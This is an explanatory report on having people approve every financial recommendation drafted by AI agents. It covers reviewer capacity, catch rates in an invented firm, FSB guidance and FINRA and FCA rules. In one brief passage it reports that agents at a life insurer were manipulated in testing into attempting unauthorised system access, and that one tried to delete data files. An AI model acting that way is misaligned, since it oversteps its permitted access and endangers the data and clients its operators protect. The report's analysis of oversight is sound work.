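# Full human review of AI agents in financial advice: capacity, regulation and how well it catches errors

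## What full human review of an AI adviser means

Full human review, also called 100 percent pre-approval, means that a person examines every financial recommendation an AI agent prepares, and approves it or sends it back, before it takes effect. An AI agent here is a system built on a language model that plans and takes several steps towards a goal. It can gather a client's records, compare products, choose one, and draft the advice or place the order. A recommendation is a suggestion to a particular client to buy, sell, hold or switch a financial product. Under partial review, a person examines only some of the recommendations, chosen at random, by risk, or both. Firms usually adopt full review as a compensating control, a safeguard used in place of one that is missing or too weak.

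The reviewer mainly checks suitability, the requirement that a recommendation fit the client's aims, means, knowledge and tolerance of loss. The legal test differs by country. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, explains that a broker in the United States must be able to show that a recommendation served the client's best interest, given its cost, the client's profile and the reasonable alternatives. A reviewer judges suitability on the facts available at the time, so a fund's later gain or loss does not show whether the recommendation was suitable.

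### The path of one recommendation

In an invented example, a 61-year-old woman with $80,000 in savings asks her advice firm what to do with it. In a meeting, she mentions that she will need half the money in eighteen months to help her daughter buy a flat. A transcription tool turns the conversation into notes. The agent collects those notes, her income and holdings from the client database, and her answers to a questionnaire about how much loss she could stand. It compares the funds on the firm's approved list, picks a share fund for the whole sum, and drafts a letter explaining its reasons. The letter and the data behind it then go into a reviewer's queue.

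The recommendation is unsuitable because the agent left the daughter's flat out when it condensed the meeting notes. The letter reads well, the fund is on the list, the fees are correct and the level of risk matches the questionnaire, so a reviewer who reads only the letter will find nothing to object to. A reviewer who opens the notes can find the problem in a minute or two. Debevoise advises firms to train their professionals to check an AI tool's factual claims against primary sources, and warns that chaining several AI tasks together can create more risk than the sum of the separate steps. This happens on a small scale in the savings case, where the final letter presents the incomplete summary of the client's circumstances as fact.

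If the reviewer returns the file, the agent or a human adviser corrects it and it goes through the queue again. If the reviewer approves it, the letter goes to the client, and the firm places the order if she accepts.

That sequence protects the client most, because a person approves the advice before she sees it. A firm can also send the letter first and hold only the order for approval. The client's money is still safe at that point, but she has read the advice and perhaps acted on it elsewhere, and if the reviewer sends it back, the firm has to tell her that it has changed its mind. An order check also misses every recommendation that produces no order, such as advice to hold a fund that the client ought to sell. But in accounts where the client has authorised the firm to trade without asking each time, there may be no letter to check, and the last chance to stop a mistake is just before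 the order is placed.

Once the order has gone through, a reviewer can only repair the damage, by reversing the trade, compensating the client and dealing with any tax the sale triggered. A firm that reads every file the following week is doing a thorough audit, but not full review in the sense used here, because the recommendations took effect without approval. A firm can do both. Debevoise recommends that a qualified professional evaluate AI-generated advice before anyone acts on it, and also suggests that compliance staff periodically examine samples of it.

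Some recommendations lose value by the hour while they wait for approval. Debevoise points out that people will struggle to approve time-sensitive trading ideas before other investors' AI tools have exploited the same opportunity. A delay of a day or two hardly matters for the woman with the savings account, and much ordinary financial planning is probably closer to her case than to trading.

### Approving everything, stepping in, and checking afterwards

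*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), names the different kinds of human oversight. The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its practices are not binding.

The FSB uses "human-in-the-loop" to mean that a human approves every decision an AI system makes. Its draft suggests this approach where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim. Full review applies this oversight to recommendations.

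Under "human-on-the-loop" oversight, a person intervenes periodically or only when necessary, for instance when the system gives its output a low confidence score. In an advice firm, recommendations would go straight to clients unless something triggered an alert, such as an unusually large sum or missing data. The savings client's file would trigger no alert unless the firm had built a check that compares the draft with the original notes.

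The FSB uses "AI-in-the-loop" for arrangements in which software helps people supervise, for example by producing automated alerts that they respond to. A firm can combine this with full review by having a second system mark doubtful passages while the reviewer still reads and decides on every file.

The draft has no separate term for checks made after the event. The word "periodically" in its definition of human-on-the-loop covers some of them, and another passage describes people spot-checking generative AI output to confirm that it stays consistent over time. "Contestability", a way for people to appeal against an AI system's output, also applies after the event, but it relies on the client to notice that something is wrong. The remaining terms concern the whole system. "Human-in-command" refers to people who set the limits of an agent's autonomy and manage its overall effects, and a "kill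 switch" lets them halt or constrain the agent.

Full human review means that a person approves each individual recommendation. A firm that says "a human approves everything" may mean only the rules or templates its agent uses. In one of the Financial Stability Board's case studies, a large bank's agent watches for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud team approves every new rule before it goes live, but nobody approves the millions of payments the bank processes each day. An advice firm could similarly approve a handful of standard portfolios once and let the agent assign clients to them. A person would then have approved every portfolio, but nobody would have checked whether each client's portfolio fits that client, which is the purpose of the suitability requirement.

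Software companies are starting to let advice firms set how much human oversight an agent gets. Financial Reporter's *Will agentic AI finally shrink the advice gap?*, an article from the British adviser-software company intelliflo, describes three levels of control that the company is building. In co-pilot mode, the adviser reviews and carries out everything. In supervised mode, the agent prepares an action and waits for approval. In autonomous mode, the agent carries out low-risk, high-volume steps that the firm has cleared in advance. The firm chooses the level for each task, so a single client's case can involve more than one. For example, the agent might chase a missing pension document unaided, then wait for approval after drafting the advice.

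The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the report's practices remain voluntary and call for human supervision proportionate to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each application. The final text is firmer about agents than the draft. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and wants firms to set risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. Such triggers imply that some of an agent's actions need no approval, so this falls well short of a call for full review. The FSB also withdrew the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now stresses that agents do not reason as people do and may interpret their goals in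 unexpected ways. This matters for any firm that plans to model its review on the way it checks a trainee's work.

### What advice firms use agents for in late 2026

AI tools of some kind are now common in advice firms. EdexLive's *Eight in ten financial planners expect AI adoption within a year* reports on a survey of more than 8,000 planners in 37 countries, in which eight in ten firms used AI or planned to within twelve months, up from six in ten in 2025. Among American advisers surveyed in May 2026 for Edward Jones' *More Human, Not Less* (2026), 82 percent already used such tools. In intelliflo's survey of British advice professionals, use rose from 43 percent in 2025 to 74 percent in 2026. The company sells such software, so its figure calls for some caution, but it is consistent with the others.

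Most of this use is for tasks around the advice rather than for choosing the product. The most common uses in the intelliflo survey were note-taking, transcription and report writing. ABA Banking Journal's *The AI-agent era in financial services is just beginning* (2026) lists the recurring uses of the first generation of tools in wealth management: meeting preparation and notes, internal search, planning support, plan reviews and rebalancing. Its example is a Morgan Stanley tool that, with the client's consent, takes notes in a meeting, lists the action items and drafts an email for the adviser to edit and send.

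Morningstar's *Retirement Advisors Draw a Line With AI* shows most clearly where advisers stop using AI. It draws on a survey of 338 American advisers to workplace retirement plans. About 72 percent used AI at least experimentally for meeting notes and 69 percent for client emails. But 64 percent did not use it for fiduciary documents and investment policy statements, which record how a plan's money should be managed and why, and 60 percent did not use it to compare plans and fees. Only about one in eight used it regularly for either task. For investment research, 38 percent did not use AI and 32 percent were experimenting, which leaves about 30 percent who used it regularly. Advisers to retirement plans mostly serve employers, so these percentages may not apply to firms that advise households.

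All of those surveys concern AI tools in general, and the evidence on agents is thinner. Greg Ruppert is an executive at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, he describes agents at FINRA's member firms as moving from discussion into "early practical deployment". He says firms are beginning to explore agents that devise trading strategies and execute transactions, among other types, but he gives no figures for how many firms use them. In October 2025 Debevoise wrote that some firms were starting to test whether AI tools could research, analyse and select investments on their own.

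The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cites a much higher figure from a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in which 52 percent of respondents reported active use of agents, 29 percent in pilots and 23 percent at a larger scale. Those respondents come from the whole financial sector, and the article lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work as uses. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence of generative AI in fully autonomous trading, but it found several institutions using AI to support robo-advice, including client profiling and rebalancing. Robo-advice (online portfolio management with little or no human contact) is older than language models and often runs on fixed rules, so its existence is weak evidence that firms use agents.

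Autonomous advice from agents therefore looks uncommon in late 2026, and in a typical advice firm AI produces material for a human adviser to work with. This differs from full review in how errors are likely to be caught, because the adviser who edits a drafted email was at the meeting and would probably remember details such as the daughter's flat, while a reviewer who takes files from a queue may never have met the client and knows only what is in the file.

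### The invented firm

The calculations in the following sections all use one invented advice firm that has gone further than most real firms in using AI. Its figures are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, not estimates of how any real agent or reviewer performs.

The firm's agent drafts 300 recommendations a day. Twenty reviewers each spend up to 6 hours a day on review and take 20 minutes per file, so the day's work fills 100 of the 120 hours available. This calculation doesn't cover how long files wait in the queue. The volume is high but plausible. One insurer in the Financial Stability Board's case studies receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a client, roughly 190 per working day, and an AI system now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds for the underwriting team to review. Twenty minutes is short compared with the time it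 takes to write a report by hand. In intelliflo's survey, 30 percent of advice professionals spend three hours or more on a single report.

Of the 300 drafts, 15 are unsuitable and 285 are sound. The reviewers return 9 of the unsuitable drafts and 36 of the sound ones.

| Drafts per day | Returned | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Sound | 36 | 249 | 285 |
| Total | 45 | 255 | 300 |

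The catch rate is the share of unsuitable recommendations that the reviewer returns, here 9 of 15, or 60 percent. An escaped error is an unsuitable recommendation that the reviewer approves. The firm has 6 a day, or 1,500 in a year of 250 working days. A false return is a sound recommendation that the reviewer returns. The firm has 36 a day, which is about 13 percent of its sound recommendations and four out of five of all returns. Review thus lowers the unsuitable share from 5 percent of the agent's drafts to about 2.4 percent of approved recommendations.

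In practice, a reviewer may send back a suitable recommendation because the letter explains it badly. That counts as a false return here, even though it does the client some good.

A real firm would also know only the totals in the bottom row of the table, 45 returns and 255 approvals. Those totals would be the same whether the reviewers had caught all 15 unsuitable drafts and returned 30 sound ones, or had caught none and returned 45 sound ones. To measure its catch rate, the firm needs files whose correct answer someone has established independently of the reviewer.

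## Why full review is used as a compensating control

The invented firm's agent drafts 15 unsuitable recommendations a day. The firm may not be able to get a better agent soon, perhaps because it bought this one from a supplier that will not explain how it works, or because its engineers need months to find the fault. Until then, the firm can stop using the agent, limit it to simple cases, or have a person approve everything it drafts. Approval is meant to keep the agent's mistakes from reaching clients without changing the agent itself.

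The Financial Stability Board describes the same approach in computer security. When a firm cannot yet patch a known software flaw, it can put a filter in front of the software to intercept attempts to exploit it. The flaw remains, but the firm has time to plan a permanent fix.

### What a substitute safeguard has to achieve

Auditors needed rules for compensating controls long before AI agents existed. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of American listed companies. Its standard on internal control, AS 2201, requires an auditor who finds a weak control to judge how serious the weakness is, taking into account any other control that compensates for it. The compensating control counts only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect an error that could matter to readers of the accounts.

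Suppose a small company lets one bookkeeper both record and pay invoices, and the owner compensates by reading the bank statement every month. If the owner queries only payments above $50,000, the bookkeeper could steal $5,000 at a time for years. Querying smaller payments too would reduce the possible losses, but the weakness would remain, because one person would still be doing two jobs that ought to be separate.

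The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which applies to businesses that handle card data, has a more formal procedure. A business may replace a required safeguard with another if a genuine technical or business constraint stops it from meeting the requirement. The replacement must offset the risk that the original safeguard addresses. For example, a business that cannot encrypt its administrators' passwords as they cross a network cannot use complex passwords instead, because an eavesdropper can read a complex password as easily as a simple one. The replacement must also go beyond what the standard already requires, so that the business doesn't count one safeguard twice. The business records the constraint, the risk and the replacement on a worksheet, and an assessor reviews the arrangement every year.

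An advice firm that took these conditions seriously would first have to name the faults its reviewers should catch. A reviewer who only compares the savings client's letter with the risk questionnaire will never find the missing flat, however carefully they read. Other faults leave no trace in the letter. DIGIT describes a case study from the Financial Stability Board's final report in which a large life insurer found, during testing, that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

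The card industry's ban on double counting also applies to advice firms. Many checked their human advisers' files before they bought any AI. If such a firm puts the agent's drafts through the same check at the same depth, it has added nothing to compensate for the agent's weaknesses.

In this setting, precision depends largely on the catch rate. Suppose the invented firm's board limits unsuitable recommendations to 1 percent of those clients receive. The reviewers approve 249 sound recommendations a day, so they could let through at most 2 unsuitable ones. They would have to return 13 of the 15 unsuitable drafts, a catch rate of 87 percent. They actually return 9, which prevents more than half of the harm but leaves the firm above the board's limit.

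Neither standard makes independence a separate condition, but a check cannot make up for faults in something it relies on. PCAOB staff told auditors in 2013 that when a manager's review relies on a computer-generated report, the review is only as good as the report. Similarly, a review that relies on the agent's summary of a meeting is only as good as that summary. The reviewer also needs some independence from the people who want the agent to succeed. The Financial Stability Board suggests that the staff who monitor an AI system after launch should not be the staff who designed it.

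According to the same PCAOB guidance, a signature on a review is little or no evidence that the review works. A useful record would show which documents the reviewer opened, what she compared, and why she approved or returned the file. Devin, who answered the Financial Stability Board's consultation as a private individual, wanted firms to be able to prove, for each important decision, why relying on the AI output was justified at the time. A firm that logs only names and times for 255 approvals a day cannot prove this.

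### Three weaknesses that more oversight may cover

The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft lists more human oversight among the possible compensating controls for each of three situations: when people cannot explain how a system reaches its outputs, when the system does badly in tests, and when an outside supplier discloses too little about it.

| Weakness | Extra human oversight | Other options in the draft | Further step |
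|---|---|---|---|
| Limited explainability | Heightened scrutiny of outputs after deployment | Limits on use, comparison with rival models, stress tests, tighter data controls, more validation | Consider a more explainable system, or one without AI, even if it performs worse |
| Poor test results | More intensive oversight | Adjustments to outputs, restriction to lower-risk work | Update, redevelop or retire the system |
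| Too little supplier information | Closer monitoring, benchmarking, stricter approval for certain actions | More testing before launch, low-risk uses first, warranties and indemnities | Possibly decline the supplier's system |

Full review can partly compensate for limited explainability, because a reviewer can catch some bad advice from the facts of the case alone. A reviewer does not need to know how a language model works to see that a woman who needs $40,000 in eighteen months should not put all her savings into shares. The facts help much less when the agent picks one of several reasonable funds. They also cannot reveal that the agent has been favouring one provider's funds across thousands of clients, since each letter may look fine by itself. The reasons the agent gives in its letter may not reveal why it chose a fund either, because they need not match the steps that led to the choice.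 For agents, the Financial Stability Board recommends using activity logs to examine the intermediate steps as well as the final output. It also accepts opaque systems more readily in some fraud detection than in decisions with a large effect on customers, and investment advice is closer to the latter.

When an agent has done badly in tests, the usefulness of review depends on how much the tests revealed about why. If they show that the agent drops facts from meeting notes, the firm can tell its reviewers to read the notes first, so that they look for that fault. If nobody understands the reasons for the bad results, the reviewers can only read everything with more suspicion. The draft says that compensating controls for poor performance are often a stopgap until the firm can deal with the cause. It also describes a large bank that postponed a machine-learning model it had built for its trading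 business and kept the existing model, which used no AI, instead of relying on a stopgap. Tests had shown that the new model did not consistently beat the existing one and that its training data did not represent the data it would meet in use.

Full review helps least when a firm knows too little about its supplier, because reviewers can see the recommendations but not where the supplier sends client data, how it trained the model or when it plans to replace the model. The draft calls compensating controls for this weakness "sub-optimal". Some of the banks in its case studies check suppliers' release notes for new AI features that the bank has not approved, and require suppliers by contract to announce changes. Indemnities belong on the list because they cover damage after it has happened, but they do not help the client who has already received the advice.

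The final report of 15 October 2026 keeps the option of compensating controls. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report, says that firms should choose more explainable systems where appropriate and feasible, or consider compensating controls. According to DIGIT, the revisions after the consultation added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The main change on agents is the call for risk-based approval triggers, which suggests approval of selected actions.

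### Full review goes further than regulators ask

The draft refers to heightened scrutiny, more intensive oversight and stricter approval for certain actions, none of which requires a person to approve everything. A firm could follow this wording by reading a larger sample of files, or by holding only recommendations above a certain sum for review. The Financial Stability Board lists human-in-the-loop oversight separately, as one of the forms a firm might choose. For agents in particular, the draft suggests approval at checkpoints for high-risk actions and a second signature on transactions above a set value.

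No financial regulator appears to require full review to make up for a weakness in an AI agent. Some rules do require a person to approve certain recommendations or transactions, but for reasons that have little to do with AI (see the next section). Firms that have a person approve everything have therefore mostly gone beyond what regulators require, though guidance can still influence their choice. The law firm Skadden expects the FSB's sound practices to affect how national supervisors work, even though the practices are not binding (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). A firm that describes its full review as a compensating control should expect a supervisor to ask which weakness the review is meant to address.

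Firms have a good reason to go further than the guidance. Selective approval requires telling risky files from safe ones before anyone reads them, and a firm cannot do that if it does not understand its agent's mistakes. Reading every file avoids this problem, which matters for files that look as ordinary as the savings client's. However, reviewers then spend about as much time on the safest file as on the most dangerous one, and the invented firm needs twenty people to review them all.

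The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the Financial Stability Board's restrained recommendations on oversight as shaped by the limits of what human review can achieve at scale. The Board's draft does say that firms may come to need AI to help with oversight as they use AI in more places.

Industry bodies mostly welcomed this flexible approach. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists respondents to the consultation ranging from national banking associations to small AI companies. GRIP's *Industry bodies broadly approve of FSB responsible AI adoption proposals* reports that the American Bankers Association and the Institute of International Finance generally supported practices that do not prescribe particular methods, and suggested changes to definitions, case studies and some of the practices. The savings banks' association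 WSBI-ESBG found the practices broadly comprehensive and clear, and said the draft handled human oversight, among other elements, appropriately. A general duty to approve every AI output would be hard to reconcile with this support for a flexible approach.

MSP Advisory, by contrast, thought the practices were too loose. It objected to a passage in which the Financial Stability Board recommends setting performance thresholds in advance but concedes that this may be harder for agents. It compared an agent with a trading desk, which it said may not trade at all if it cannot state its limits in advance. It wanted firms to define an agent's permitted and prohibited actions, its hard limits and the triggers for calling in a person before using it for important work. This is also a serious challenge to full review, because a firm can start reviewing everything without deciding what its agent may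 do, leaving reviewers to work out the limits one file at a time.

### Brokers with disciplinary records and trainee advisers

Advice firms already supervise some people more closely than others. In Regulatory Notice 18-15 (April 2018), FINRA told American brokerage firms how to supervise brokers with a history of misconduct. A firm should consider a written plan of heightened supervision, tailored to the broker's past misconduct. A licensed supervisor takes charge of the plan, the broker receives extra training relevant to that misconduct, and both acknowledge the plan in writing. The firm periodically checks whether the plan is working. FINRA does not require approval of every recommendation the broker makes, but a firm may choose to require it.

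Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, studied the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that those with past misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. This is good evidence for singling these brokers out, but it does not show how much misconduct heightened supervision prevents.

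Trainee advisers in Britain are a closer match for a new agent, because the firm is unsure of their competence, not their honesty. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's training and competence rules, advisers can begin to advise clients before the firm has assessed them as competent, as long as they are appropriately supervised. They have up to four years to gain the required qualification. The regulator expects supervision to be much more intensive before the assessment than after it. It also expects the firm to have clear criteria for relaxing supervision, so that the firm can show when and why it did so. Here too, full review is the firm's choice, and many firms meet these rules by checking every file from a new adviser before the client sees it.

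Using an AI agent resembles these cases in that a firm lets someone or something of uncertain reliability serve clients while a qualified person watches, and the firm stays responsible for the advice. How closely that person watches depends on the record so far. Under the British rules, the criteria for reducing supervision are also decided in advance, which many AI projects don't do. A later section discusses how a firm might set such criteria for an agent.

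### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference between the agent and a trainee is volume. If a trainee writes four recommendations a week, the hypothetical firm's agent does the work of 375 trainees. A trainee's supervisor can read each file slowly, discuss it with the trainee and remember next month that this trainee tends to overlook short-term spending needs. The agent's reviewers each take about 15 files a day from a shared queue, and no one sees more than a small part of the agent's work.

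This matters because an agent's mistakes can have a common cause. Suppose all 15 unsuitable drafts on a given day result from one fault: the agent drops spending plans that clients mention in passing. The reviewers return 9 of these drafts between them, so at least 11 of the 20 reviewers return none, and the others may each see only one. The 9 drafts are also mixed in with 36 sound ones that reviewers returned for other reasons. Unless somebody compares the returned drafts, 20 competent reviewers can spend weeks correcting these errors without noticing that they share a cause. The fault affects every client whose meeting notes contain that kind of remark, whereas a careless trainee harms only his own clients.

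Errors that share a cause can also be easier to deal with. Once the firm finds the fault, one repair can help every future client, and the firm can search its past approvals for the same omission. Correcting the same bad habit in 375 trainees would take much longer. The Financial Stability Board recommends that firms record when people override an AI system, analyse the patterns and use them to improve both the system and the oversight. For an agent, this analysis may be as useful as sending back individual cases for correction.

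A good record can also go out of date sooner for an agent than for a person. A trainee who has produced two hundred sound files will probably work much the same way next week, but an agent may not, because its supplier can change the underlying model and the firm can rewrite its instructions or connect a new database. According to the final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. Even without such changes, small differences in the wording of a request can considerably alter a language model's answer. Two hundred sound files from an agent are evidence about one version of it in one set-up, and a firm that changes either has to decide how much of that evidence still applies.

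Heightened supervision of a broker also relies partly on the broker's own interests. He knows that another complaint could end his career, and by signing the plan he accepts that he will be watched. An agent has no career to lose, and giving it extra training means having an engineer change it. Close review may still improve the agent, but only if the firm passes the reviewers' findings to people who can act on them. For this reason, the Financial Stability Board was sensible to drop its advice about treating agents as synthetic employees. Rules for supervising staff are a reasonable starting point, but a firm that relies on them alone will have no procedure for a fault that appears in hundreds of files at once, or for an agent that changes overnight.

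### Accountability, and the charge that review only moves the blame

Firms have practical reasons to use full review despite these gaps. They can add it quickly because it requires no access to the model's internals and uses people and routines they already have. It works with an agent from any supplier. It also means that every recommendation has a named approver and a file that the firm can produce when a client complains or a regulator asks. A better agent would protect clients more cheaply in the long run, but a firm usually cannot get one quickly.

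Critics of human oversight see the named person as the problem. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who nominally control automated systems often take the blame for failures over which they had little real control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator can absorb responsibility in a way that protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice in because of automation.

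The invented firm shows how this could happen in advice. Each year 1,500 errors get past its reviewers, an average of 75 each. When the savings client complains that she cannot help her daughter, the record will show that a qualified person looked at the file and approved it. It will not show that the firm chose the agent, the 20 minutes per file and the number of reviewers.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Such policies can therefore make it easier for public bodies to adopt flawed algorithms, because the promise of a human check makes the algorithms look safe enough to use. An advice firm could reason the same way. The Financial Stability Board comes close to this reasoning when it says that compensating controls can help firms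 accept limited explainability in high-risk uses.

The simplest reply to these critics is that review does reduce risk when reviewers catch errors. In the invented firm, it keeps 9 unsuitable recommendations a day from clients, and those clients are better off regardless of who is blamed for the 6 that reviewers miss. The strength of this reply depends on the catch rate, and a later section gives the evidence on that. At a catch rate of zero, the critics would be entirely right, because the firm would have paid for twenty signatures without reducing risk.

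Even a good catch rate does not fully answer Green's question, which is what the firm would have done without the promise of review. Suppose the firm's human advisers used to give unsuitable advice in 2 percent of cases, and about 2.4 percent of the recommendations approved under the agent and its reviewers are unsuitable. Review has greatly improved the agent's advice but still left clients slightly worse off than before the agent arrived. A firm that compares the reviewed agent only with the unreviewed agent will miss this. The firm may have other reasons to go ahead, and the final report says firms should also consider the risks of not adopting AI. But the examples PYMNTS quotes, reduced competitiveness and a weaker ability to detect and manage cyber threats, mainly concern the firm and not the quality of its clients' advice.

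Another reply is that the reviewer's signature does not release the firm from responsibility. The Financial Stability Board says that institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring. It also says that real oversight requires people with enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. On this view, a named reviewer is valuable because she can stop the advice by refusing to approve it. This argument is persuasive if she can spend an hour on a difficult file and her manager supports her when she returns it, but much weaker if her manager judges her by how many files she approves. The draft tells firms to look into cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, which it calls rubber-stamping. It also recommends performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions.

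Green proposed that public bodies should have to show, before they adopt an algorithm with human oversight, that evidence supports the kind of oversight they plan to use. An auditor asks much the same of a compensating control. A firm that can state the fault, the measured catch rate and the limit it set beforehand has a good answer to the charge that it is only shifting blame. The invented firm has so far produced only a count of returns and approvals, which would not satisfy Green or an auditor.

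## Which recommendations the rules require a person to approve first

Full review is usually a firm's choice, but the law requires it for a few kinds of advice. An American broker may not send a client's application for a deferred variable annuity to the insurer until a qualified person at the firm has approved the purchase. A British firm that advises someone on giving up a guaranteed pension must have a specialist give or check the advice. Neither rule exempts work done by an AI agent.

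Most advice falls outside rules of this kind. To plan a review, a firm can sort its agent's outputs into three groups:

- **Approval before use.** A person must approve each output before the firm sends it or acts on it.
- **Risk-based review.** The firm must have people supervise the outputs, but it may decide by risk which ones they read, how closely and when.
- **No rule on individual review.** The advice must still be suitable and the firm must control its systems, but nobody has to check any particular output.

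A draft's group depends on the product, the number of recipients and the country, and almost never on whether AI wrote it. A meeting summary that stays inside the firm usually belongs to the last group, but the savings client's unsuitable recommendation began with such a summary. The rules are therefore a poor guide to where an agent makes mistakes.

### How approval differs from risk-based review in law

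If the law requires approval before use, a firm breaks the rule by using a single unapproved output, even if the advice is excellent. Under risk-based review, a supervisor assesses whether the firm designed and ran a reasonable system. An unsuitable recommendation can then reach a client unread without the firm breaching the review rule, if it had good reason to review other files instead.

The firm may still have to answer for that recommendation, because suitability is a separate duty. This also limits how far full review protects a firm legally, since approval doesn't make an unsuitable recommendation suitable. The invented firm's reviewers approve 6 unsuitable recommendations a day.

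Regulators also publish guidance. It creates no duty to approve recommendations, but a firm that ignores it may find it harder to defend its system as reasonable.

### Transactions at American brokers

Brokers in the United States must follow FINRA's rules. Its general rule on oversight, *3110. Supervision*, requires firms to have procedures under which a registered principal (a person licensed to supervise) reviews all of the firm's securities transactions and records the review in writing. The rule took effect in December 2014, long before firms used language models (FINRA, *Regulatory Notice 14-10*, 2014).

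A supplementary provision, 3110.05, allows a firm to meet this requirement with a risk-based system instead of full review. The principal need not examine every transaction in detail if the system gives the firm enough information to concentrate on the areas with the most violations and the most serious risks. The rule also does not require the review to come before the trade.

The invented firm could therefore sort its agent's orders by product, size and type of client, and have principals read only those that stand out. The savings client's order probably wouldn't stand out, so being legally allowed to review selectively is of little use to a firm that doesn't yet know how its agent fails.

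The requirement also covers only transactions, not recommendations. Advice to keep a poor fund produces no transaction, so only the firm's broader duties apply to it. One of these duties is Regulation Best Interest, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend something. In its published answers to firms' questions, FINRA confirms that the regulation applies when a broker uses AI to recommend a securities transaction or an investment strategy.

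Rule 3110 also bars supervisors from supervising their own activities, and from reporting to the people they supervise or depending on them for pay, with an exception for firms too small to comply. If an adviser asks the agent for a draft, edits it and sends it to her client, she has made the recommendation, so her own careful reading of the draft cannot count as the firm's supervisory review. Someone else has to do that review if the file is among those the firm has decided to review.

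### Annuities, where each purchase needs approval

A deferred variable annuity is a contract with an insurance company. The client pays in money, which is invested in funds, and can draw an income years later. Fees can be high, and clients who leave early often pay a surrender charge.

FINRA's *2330. Members' Responsibilities Regarding Deferred Variable Annuities* requires a registered principal to approve or reject every recommended purchase or exchange before the firm sends the application to the insurer. The principal has at most seven business days after the firm's supervisory office receives a complete and correct application. She may approve it only after determining that there is a reasonable basis to believe the transaction suits the client, and she must document and sign her decision either way.

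The rule also specifies much of what the principal must consider. The client must know, in general terms, about surrender charges, fees, market risk and the possible tax penalty for selling before age 59½. The client must also stand to benefit from features such as tax-deferred growth or a death benefit. If the client is exchanging one annuity for another, the principal weighs any new charges and lost benefits, and whether the client has made another exchange in the past 36 months.

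Before recommending an annuity, the firm must make reasonable efforts to learn the client's time horizon, need for ready cash and intended use of the contract, among other facts. If the agent had recommended an annuity to the savings client, the rule would have required the firm to look for facts like her plan to help her daughter in eighteen months. Reviewers of ordinary fund recommendations have no such list unless the firm writes one.

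The individual who recommends the annuity must sign a determination that it is suitable, and the principal then signs a separate decision. Software can't take on the first person's responsibilities, so in practice a firm whose agent drafts annuity recommendations needs one person to adopt the draft as a recommendation and another to approve it. If the invented firm's 20 reviewers adopted the drafts, the firm would still need a principal to approve them.

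Approval under this rule protects the client's money more than it protects her from bad advice. A principal must approve the application before the firm sends it to the insurer, but by then the client may already have read the recommendation and agreed to it. With her knowledge, the firm may also forward her money before approval if the insurer has agreed in writing to hold it separately, to issue no contract until the principal approves, and to return the money if the principal rejects the application or the client asks for it back.

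The rule covers the initial choice of funds inside an annuity, but not later switches between them or money the client adds after the purchase. An agent that rebalances an existing annuity therefore falls under the risk-based regime of Rule 3110. The annuity rule also excludes most employer retirement plans, unless the firm makes a recommendation to an individual member.

Besides individual approvals, FINRA requires the firm to watch for staff whose rate of annuity exchanges looks too high, and to have procedures to correct them. Reviewers who draw files from a shared queue would easily miss such a pattern. The duty refers to people who work for the firm, but a firm could sensibly also count exchanges by AI agent and by agent version.

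### Letters, standard paragraphs and chatbots

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* covers the text an agent writes for clients and sorts written messages by audience. A message that reaches 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30-day period is correspondence. If it reaches more than 25, it is a retail communication, and a principal must approve it before the firm uses it. The firm must also supervise correspondence, but it may decide based on risk how much to review before sending.

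Whether a recommendation needs approval first depends on how many people receive it, regardless of how much any one of them has at stake. A newsletter recommending a fund to 26 people needs prior approval, but a letter telling one client to put all her savings in the same fund counts as correspondence and does not.

Agents make this boundary hard to apply. Suppose an agent writes to 40 clients in a month, using the same three paragraphs about a share fund in every letter and changing only the names, sums and a few personal details. These could be 40 pieces of correspondence or one retail communication with 40 variations, and the rule's definitions do not specify how similar the letters must be to count as one. A cautious firm would have a principal approve the shared paragraphs before the agent uses them and supervise the personal parts as correspondence. The shared wording would then be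 approved whichever definition applies, but this approval would not establish whether the fund suits each client.

Some retail communications do not need a principal's approval before they go out. A firm may supervise posts in an interactive online forum the way it supervises correspondence. It may do the same for messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. FINRA's examples of such messages are general commentary on the day's markets and factual explanations of retirement accounts. An AI agent can therefore send an explanation of how a pension works without a principal's approval, but if the message also recommends a particular fund and goes to enough people, a principal must approve it first.

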